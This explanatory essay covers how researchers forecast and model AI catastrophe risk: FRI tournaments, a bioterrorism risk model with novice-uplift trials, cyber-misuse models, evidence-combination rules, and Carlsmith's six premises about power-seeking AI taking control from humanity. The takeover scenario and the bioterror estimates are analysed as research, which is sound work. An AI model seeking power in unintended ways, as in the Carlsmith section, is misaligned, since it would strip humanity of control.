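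FRI researchers Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had hardly changed anyone's view in the earlier tournament either. They suggest this was because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will prove them wrong. Participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

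Participants who were better at guessing other people's answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did well mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting with one another. Their accuracy may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views more than skill at predicting the future.

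People who already hold a firm view have to decide how much to defer to such results. The blogger Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* he asked whether he should lower it. An outsider with no strong view has good reason to give the tournament some weight, since its participants thought longer and harder than survey respondents do. The right amount of weight depends on whether anyone can be skilled at this kind of question.

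### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", think nobody can say how large the risk is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how a forecaster might justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

One way to estimate a risk is to look at a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. For car accidents, the choice of reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can accept. For human extinction caused by AI, researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

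A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on how technology and governance develop, and nobody has a theory of either that would support such a calculation.

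The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on FRI's chart. Narayanan and Kapoor say these two figures differ by a factor of 100 or more. They also read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

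Part of their objection is political. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a contested belief that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, the people who lose out are entitled to a fuller explanation than that experts put the risk at 3%.

They also suspect that the numbers are too high because of who supplies them. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with others who believe the same. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps heavily with effective altruism, so worry about AI may be one reason people take it up. A shared bias of this kind would soon show up in election forecasts, which can be checked against results, but there are no results for checking forecasts of AI extinction.

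This suspicion is fair, but selection can also bias forecasts the other way. Superforecasters earn the title on short-range questions about politics and economics, where the safest answer is often that little will change. Selecting people who do well on such questions may favor those who are slow to expect a break with the past. Narayanan and Kapoor set such possibilities aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict AI.

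### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we cannot identify the best forecasters of extinction from their records on other questions. Two forecasters, F and G, predict many events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always knows the true chance and states it. G also knows it but never states a chance below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose true chance is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and for rare disasters G's estimates can be thousands of times too high.

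A common way to mark forecasts is the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives probability q to an event receives

ln(q) if it happens, and ln(1 − q) if it does not

so a score closer to zero is better. Take an event with a true chance of 0.1%. F says 0.1% and G says 1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the event doesn't happen, and F beats G by about 0.009. In the remaining case F loses to G by 2.3. On average F gains about 0.007 per event of this kind.

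Events with a true chance below 1% make up only a hundredth of the total, and F and G give the same forecasts on all the rest, so F's average lead over all events is only about 0.000025. Luck moves a single score by around 0.5, about 20,000 times as much, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. So, by Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

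The figure depends heavily on the set-up, in which F and G predict different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally wherever they agreed, and somewhat more than 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, a little over a thousand would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody could detect G's habit from the record is therefore too strong. But the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, so they are right about any record that exists today. A forecaster who had proved excellent at predicting rare floods and bank failures might also have no special insight into AI.

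The logarithmic score also encourages forecasters who are unsure how unlikely an event is to choose a number towards the top of their range. A forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, while a forecast of 1% loses almost nothing when the true probability is one in a million.

The tournament's organizers had expected much of this. Shortly before it began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) said that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

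### Deciding without a number

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. On costs alone, the safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 0.02%. A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the chance is acting as though the chance were below 0.02%, and would be easier to correct if they stated that assumption.

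Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do no net harm if the risk is negligible. Some policies pass that test, but the two writers also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be so confident that restrictions are a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also use numbers themselves. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

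They are more convincing when they say that a bare percentage should not decide a contested policy. The objection is weaker when the percentage comes with reasons, because critics can challenge those reasons. Risk models such as Righetti's, which break a harm into steps, can provide them. Precision may also matter less than the dispute suggests. One sceptic in FRI's 2023 project wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, since both are far too high. That argument wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the true figure could be far below 1%.

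Both sides accept forecasts of nearer and more definite events, where forecasters can build a track record. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such questions are often trivial. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

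### How the forecasts have turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the participants' forecasts. Both groups had expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result on three benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

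| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four questions all concern one wave of progress in language models, so a single surprise could explain most of the error. But forecasters have underestimated progress in other exercises too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. At first, the forecasts of both AI experts and superforecasters were far too low. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

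The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake later, when the pace of progress should have been familiar. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was certainly too low, because it was a forecast of the best score, but the result does not show that five years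 of progress happened in a few weeks.

Not all forecasters have guessed low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which most respondents expected human-level AI by 2040 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, though about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. This is some evidence that people who worry about such outcomes are good judges of near-term progress.

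The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies, expecting green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did. The experts' median forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

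The most consequential forecasting error concerns biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), an FRI study with GovAI researchers among its authors, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 tested and found that it had already done so in 2025.

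### From missed progress to harm

The people in the tournament who best predicted AI progress did not agree about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. The evidence is limited, since only thirty-eight questions had resolved and only some of them were about AI. The next large batch will resolve in 2030. But nobody can yet dismiss either camp's view of extinction risk because of its forecasting record.

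A forecast of harm combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a judgement about what would happen then. Benchmarks have tested only the first part. In the biology study, the experts gave the two parts separately, and they were wrong about the first. By their own reasoning, the yearly risk was already about five times as high as they had thought, unless they no longer believed the test measured the right ability. The same experts thought safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA could bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

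Other FRI exercises suggest a similar adjustment. Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1%, a little over four times as high, on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to replace human labour cheaply, would arrive by 2070. The 2026 panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone who has underestimated AI should therefore expect to raise their estimate of harm, perhaps severalfold if they had expected very little progress, but by less if they already thought rapid progress fairly likely.

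A correction of this size still leaves sceptics well below pessimists. The AI experts who answered the same follow-up question gave 6% if AGI arrived by 2070, six times the superforecasters' figure. The sceptics in the 2023 project also expected very powerful AI this century, yet they put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Most of the disagreement is about what people and AI systems would do once such systems exist, and no benchmark measures that. Forecasters might put the risk too low by overlooking ways for AI to do harm, or too high by underestimating how fast governments and companies would respond.

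We can learn little from the lack of a disaster so far. If the yearly chance of a large epidemic has been 1.5% since 2025, we would still expect to have seen none. We might learn more by asking about the steps that could lead to a disaster. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot that asked how likely AI progress was to speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers by 2027, and how likely such a speed-up was to have extreme effects on society. Events could settle the first question within a few years.

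## How do researchers build a risk estimate from thin evidence?

Researchers also ask about separate steps when they estimate the risk of a harm that has never happened. A risk model traces the steps from a hazard to a harm and gives each step a probability or a size. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe two tasks that belong together, working out how a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how bad each path is. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation routinely do both. AI companies mostly measure what their systems can do, which Touzet and colleagues regard as only an input to a risk estimate.

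Suppose a harm requires three events. The first has a 10% chance, the second has a 50% chance if the first happens, and the third has a 20% chance if both have happened. The chance of the harm is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. The three numbers can come from different sources, such as a crime database, a laboratory trial and a panel of experts. Because each number is uncertain, researchers usually give it a range, then have a computer draw a value from each range and multiply the values, many thousands of times. The spread of results from this Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the final answer is.

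### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of this kind to find out what a worrying test result would mean for public safety. He chose a narrow scenario in which a group of at most five people, acting for no state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Such attackers are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could help them a lot. The model leaves out states, bigger groups and germs that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

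The calculation is

yearly chance of an epidemic = N × L × O × R × E

where N is the number of people with a given education and enough money, L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles such as the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, and E is the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Multiplying the result by D, the deaths in such an epidemic, gives the expected deaths per year. Righetti did the calculation separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else with enough money.

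Some of the best evidence is for the number of people (N). American statistics record how many people earn each kind of degree, and Righetti adjusted them for age, wealth and the population of the rest of the world.

For laboratory success (L), he knew of no public study that had measured how well novices do, so he compared several weak sources. Twelve experts in an earlier study had put the chance at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey, implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biologists. As a rough check, he calculated the chance of success if people made mistakes as often as they do in other skilled work, such as surgery. He settled on 1% and 20%.

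Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long past terrorists had prepared, and checked the pattern against how soon people give up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He estimated that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would last three months, and 4% would last two years. AI would therefore have to help novices within the first few months to make much difference.

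For the practical obstacles (O), Righetti used reference classes. Ten of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon had succeeded. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War had injured their target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists had succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%, so he had to judge which cases were most like an attack with a virus.

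The share who would try (R) was even harder to estimate. Case studies included about two people in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, or roughly 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. A comparison with plots against presidents suggested 0.1 per million. Some experts in the survey gave answers equivalent to 100 per million, which Righetti thought unreasonably high. Public records also miss plots that the police stop quietly. The United States has had about eight publicly known cases involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

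Righetti drew heavily on private conversations for his 20% estimate of the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic (E). He published few details because they could help an attacker, so readers can't check this number as they can the others. He estimated deaths (D) from the record of natural epidemics, arriving at an average of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

### From 0.15% to 1.0%

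In Righetti's scenario, an AI system raises science graduates' laboratory success by ten points in a randomised trial. The graduates also use it to draw up attack plans, which a panel appointed by the US national security community rates as satisfactory. The table shows his central estimates for the present and, after each arrow, for a world with such a system. The last row gives the product of the estimates for each case.

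| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

The last row adds up to 0.77% today and 5.6% with the AI system. If one attack in five starts an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.1%. Righetti's simulations give almost the same figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, and he rounds the second to 1.0% in his summary. His 90% ranges are 0.02–1.4% today and 0.15–12.75% with the AI system. Most of the risk today comes from the small group of trained biologists, but in the AI scenario more than half comes from science graduates.

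The trial result accounts for only one of the changes in the table. If AI raised the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 11% and did nothing else, the yearly chance would be 0.47%. Righetti assumed that a system this useful would also help biologists and people without science degrees, which brings the figure to 0.68%. The rest of the increase comes from his assumption that twice as many people outside biology would try an attack if it were easier. With today's skills, the same doubling would raise the chance only from 0.15% to 0.19%, because few of the additional people would be able to carry out an attack.

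The test of attack plans, by contrast, doesn't change any number in the table, because Righetti assumed that two effects roughly cancel. AI would make the practical obstacles easier to overcome, but people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less exceptional than those who can succeed today.

He reports 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 by the rise of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but his input was 2.5 million. The numbers probably differ because 2.5 million is an average, while his headline figures of 2,000 deaths today and 14,000 with AI are medians, the middle results of his simulations. A few enormous epidemics pull the average far above the median.

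"Expected deaths" normally means the average number of deaths. If the simulated deaths follow a lognormal curve, the skewed shape that Righetti assumed for many of his inputs, his published ranges imply averages of very roughly 8,000 a year today and 58,000 with AI. The extra deaths would then average about 50,000 a year, four times the headline figure. The average is the right figure for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save.

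### What the reviewers found

In spring 2025, six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti chose the specialists partly for their differing views, and he asked all eleven reviewers to spend about five hours on the model and give their own range for every input. The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for yearly deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. GovAI's web page for the report presents the 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, which doesn't match the report.

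The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered. Williams and colleagues' survey, which had a median of 0.3%, is a better check because its respondents had not seen his figures, although their question also covered accidents. But the survey isn't fully independent, because Righetti had used other answers from it to set some of his inputs.

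The reviewers also disagreed considerably, which the medians don't show. For several inputs, one reviewer's range lay entirely above another's. The reviewers were less certain about later steps in the chain. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for the deaths.

Motivation adds the most uncertainty to the estimate of whether an epidemic happens. For science graduates, the top of Righetti's range for motivation is 100 times the bottom. The ratio is 40 for laboratory success and between four and seven for each of the other inputs. If the inputs vary independently, the chance that a science graduate causes an epidemic is uncertain by a factor of about 700. Knowing the exact value for laboratory success would cut that factor to about 200, while knowing it for motivation would cut it to about 100.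 Of these two inputs, researchers can measure only laboratory success. Righetti expects motivation to remain hard to estimate, though he thinks governments with secret intelligence could do better.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial much like the one in Righetti's scenario, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The main task was to complete a series of laboratory procedures that together model the making of a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

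There were too few successes to tell whether AI helped or hurt. A standard 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. That excludes the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, at least for the models in the trial, but not a gain of five points.

A reader can use the trial's counts to work out how far to change the input. Suppose that before the trial someone thought it equally likely that AI would add nothing, five points or ten points, an average gain of five points. The counts are about 3.5 times as likely if AI adds nothing as if it adds five points, and about 38 times as likely as if it adds ten. For each possible gain, these ratios use the success rate without AI that best fits the counts. The person should now give 76% to no gain, 22% to five points and 2% to ten, an average gain of about 1.3 points. In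 Righetti's model, a gain of 1.3 points for science graduates alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.19%, whereas a gain of five points would raise it to 0.31%.

Other results from the trial support a small positive input, so setting it to zero would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues pooled the separate procedures and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical procedure by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

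Five of the 76 participants without AI (6.6%) succeeded, while the median respondent to the earlier survey gave a science graduate only a 0.8% chance after three months of work. Volunteers for a laboratory trial may be keener than most graduates, and the procedures may not be as hard as making a real virus, which is a question of construct validity. Still, someone who takes the trial seriously might lower their estimate of what AI adds and raise their estimate of what novices can do without it.

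The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old, so an estimate for the systems of late 2026 needs a wider range, extended mostly upwards.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Righetti could at least draw on past crimes and epidemics. Joe Carlsmith had no such record when he estimated how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, he split the question into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

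| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand strategy | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
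| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy also published reviews of the argument, and the reviewers' own estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The higher figure is nearly four million times the lower one. Multiplying probabilities easily produces such gaps, because a 12-fold difference on each of six premises becomes a difference of about three million-fold in the product. Six premises at 96% each give about 78%, while six at 8% each give roughly Thorstad's figure.

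### Do many steps make the answer too low?

Some critics of Carlsmith's method, including Soares, think splitting a prediction into many steps biases the answer downwards, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to write a number as high as 95%, even when a premise deserves it. If each of six premises deserves 95%, the conclusion has a 74% chance, but a cautious person who writes 80% for each will arrive at 26%.

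People also tend to judge each step as though the earlier ones had not happened. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. By then the systems have proved hard to control and people have used them anyway, so a complete loss of control is more likely than it seems today. A chain of steps also covers only one route to a disaster, so researchers have to add the chance of reaching it by another.

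But the errors can also push the estimate up. Damage on that scale might frighten governments into shutting the systems down, in which case the fourth premise would make the fifth less likely. If someone who is already worried about AI sets the probability of each of six premises 1.5 times too high, the product will be about 11 times too high. A detailed story also tends to feel more plausible than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. Either bias could be larger, so it isn't safe to adjust every such estimate in the same direction.

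Righetti warned his reviewers about the multiple-stage fallacy and asked them for an overall estimate as well as the separate inputs. Several gave an overall estimate that differed from the product of their inputs, though across the group the two were close. One reviewer complained that the method would compound any errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through."

The link between two steps can change Righetti's estimate considerably. Somebody who succeeds at difficult laboratory work is probably capable in other ways, so he raised the share of successful novices who would also get past the practical obstacles. He writes that he raised it from about 20% to 50%, but his detailed tables use 26% and his summary uses 33%. At 50%, the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 2%, nearly double the published figure.

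### Panels of people and machines

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and disruption of infrastructure. Each model has four types of input: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. They first estimated these inputs for a world with little or no use of AI, drawing on case studies and records of real attacks. They then estimated how each input would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time already increased the expected damage.

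For one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in a two-round Delphi study. Their confidence in judging their own uncertainty varied greatly. They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Part of that difference must arise because a probability can't exceed 100%, while one expert can expect AI to increase the number of attackers by 10% and another can expect a tenfold increase. When a model multiplies quantities by probabilities, most of the spread in its results will come from the quantities.

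The experts' estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The experts agreed least about the most capable systems, which policymakers most want to understand in advance.

Assembling nine experts for every model would be slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated estimates were close to the human ones for probabilities. For quantities, the simulated estimates of how much AI would help were often much lower, and so were the estimates of total risk. The simulated estimates also expressed less uncertainty than the human ones, especially about highly capable AI. Simulated experts that run on the same language model may share its mistakes, so their lower uncertainty is not evidence of greater accuracy. Murray and colleagues had a human expert check the simulated answers for implausible ones, which would catch a wildly wrong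 number but probably not a modest bias across all of them.

### When the inputs are guesses

If the inputs to a risk estimate are guesses, their product is also a guess. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, so the figures are also a poor basis for fixed risk thresholds. Critics could reasonably ask why anyone should prefer such a number to an expert's overall hunch.

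One reason to build a model is that it makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1% and 1% may find that they agree about laboratory skill and disagree only about how many people want to start one. They can then look for evidence on that point. A model also shows what a person has to believe to reach a given conclusion. For example, someone who puts the risk in Righetti's AI scenario at only 0.01% a year, but accepts all his inputs except the frequency of attempts, must think attempts are about 100 times rarer than he does. That is well below the bottom of his range.

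Comparisons can also be more reliable than the figures they compare. Righetti's estimates with and without AI both assume a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. If the true chance were 5%, both estimates would fall to a quarter, but AI would still make an epidemic about seven times as likely. The sevenfold increase depends on his assumptions about skill and motivation, so better evidence about those would be more useful than better evidence about the 20% to someone deciding whether AI needs extra safeguards.

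Splitting an estimate into separate inputs also makes new evidence easier to use. A reader can calculate how much the trial by Hong and colleagues changes one input, whereas someone with only an overall hunch has to guess how much to adjust that hunch.

A risk model covers only the paths to harm that someone has put into it. Righetti left out states and larger groups, and Murray and colleagues picked nine kinds of attack from a much larger set. A low result is therefore a reason to worry less about the path in the model, but we can learn little from it about the total risk from AI.

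## How should researchers state and check how sure they are?

Surveys, tests and risk models often produce a single percentage. A reader who learns that some disaster has a 1% chance can't tell whether the figure comes from a long record or from a guess about how many people want to start an epidemic. Lohn argues in his May 2026 CSET brief that a single probability hides this difference. He wants experts to state separately how strong the evidence is for a risk, how strong it is against, and how much they don't know.

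He gets three answers from the half-seen die, which shows one star and two blanks. We know that one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. We know that two faces are blank, so up to four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If the hidden faces are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, so the die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The three answers follow from the triplet:

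Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Different triplets can give the same probability. An expert whose triplet for an AI catastrophe is [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, like someone who has seen every face of a four-sided die and found a star on one. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is like someone who has seen only four faces of a thousand-sided die, one of them with a star. Both triplets give a probability of 25%, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second. A policymaker who hears the first triplet has to decide whether to accept a one-in-four chance, because further research would not change it. Research could move the second expert's estimate almost anywhere.

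Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned participants, who estimated the risk at 0.1% and 25% respectively. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the two groups agreed about the evidence for catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest that they also differed in Belief, the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

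The formula for the probability assumes that what an expert doesn't know resembles what they do know. When only four faces out of a thousand are visible, that assumption determines almost the whole answer. Dividing the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 49.9%. So a triplet gives a probability only after someone decides how to treat the ignorance.

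Turning a probability back into a triplet is also hard, because an expert who says 20% might mean [0.2, 0.8, 0] or [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Lohn advises researchers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert has the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8] and another has [0, 0.6, 0.4]. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine them in evidence theory, treats them like witnesses who may or may not be reliable. The optimist has a 60% chance of holding sound evidence against catastrophe, the pessimist has a 20% chance of holding sound evidence for it, and otherwise they tell us nothing. If they are independent, multiplying gives four cases:

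| | Optimist's evidence is sound (0.6) | Optimist tells us nothing (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pessimist's evidence is sound (0.2)** | Contradiction: 0.12 | Catastrophe: 0.08 |
| **Pessimist tells us nothing (0.8)** | No catastrophe: 0.48 | Ignorance: 0.32 |

They can't both be right, so the rule discards the 0.12 and divides the other numbers by the remaining 0.88. The result is about [0.09, 0.55, 0.36], with a Belief of 9% and a Plausibility of 45%.

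Lohn's appendix also uses Yager's rule, which counts the contradiction as ignorance. That gives [0.08, 0.48, 0.44] and raises the Plausibility to 52%. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, he uses logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their matching numbers, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results. That method doesn't work for these two experts because each has a zero where the other does not. Every product except the one for ignorance is therefore zero, and the result is [0, 0, 1].

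The choice of rule for combining experts' estimates can matter less than what the experts meant by them. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each expert adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainders represent evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. An analyst who doesn't ask the experts which they meant could report either figure.

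Treating experts as independent when they aren't can be even more damaging. If ten experts each assign a claim a Belief of 10% and leave the rest as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 65%. But if all ten got their 10% from the same essay, the combined Belief should still be 10%.

### When confident experts contradict each other

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In *Zadeh's Example*, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradiction and rescales the rest, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

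A similar thing can happen with AI. If one expert is 99.9% certain of catastrophe and another is 99.9% certain there will be none, Dempster's rule gives [0.5, 0.5, 0], the triplet for a fair coin, with no ignorance. But at least one expert is obviously badly wrong and we don't know which, so the 99.8% ignorance that Yager's rule gives seems much closer to the truth.

The doctors are partly to blame, because each gave the other's diagnosis zero probability. If we treat each doctor as only 90% reliable and count the remaining 10% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour about 1% and the other two diagnoses about 47% each. Ordinary probability theory has the same problem with false certainty, because it gives the same result as Dempster's rule when two independent experts admit no ignorance.

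The rule has other anomalies, though. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (2024) describes a pattern in which the rule combines two equally reliable sources and the result looks as if one had been ignored. Brodzik and Enders, in *A Case of Combination of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, present two conflicting bodies of evidence for which the rule and probability theory give different answers. Lohn himself calls the strange and varied results an important shortcoming.

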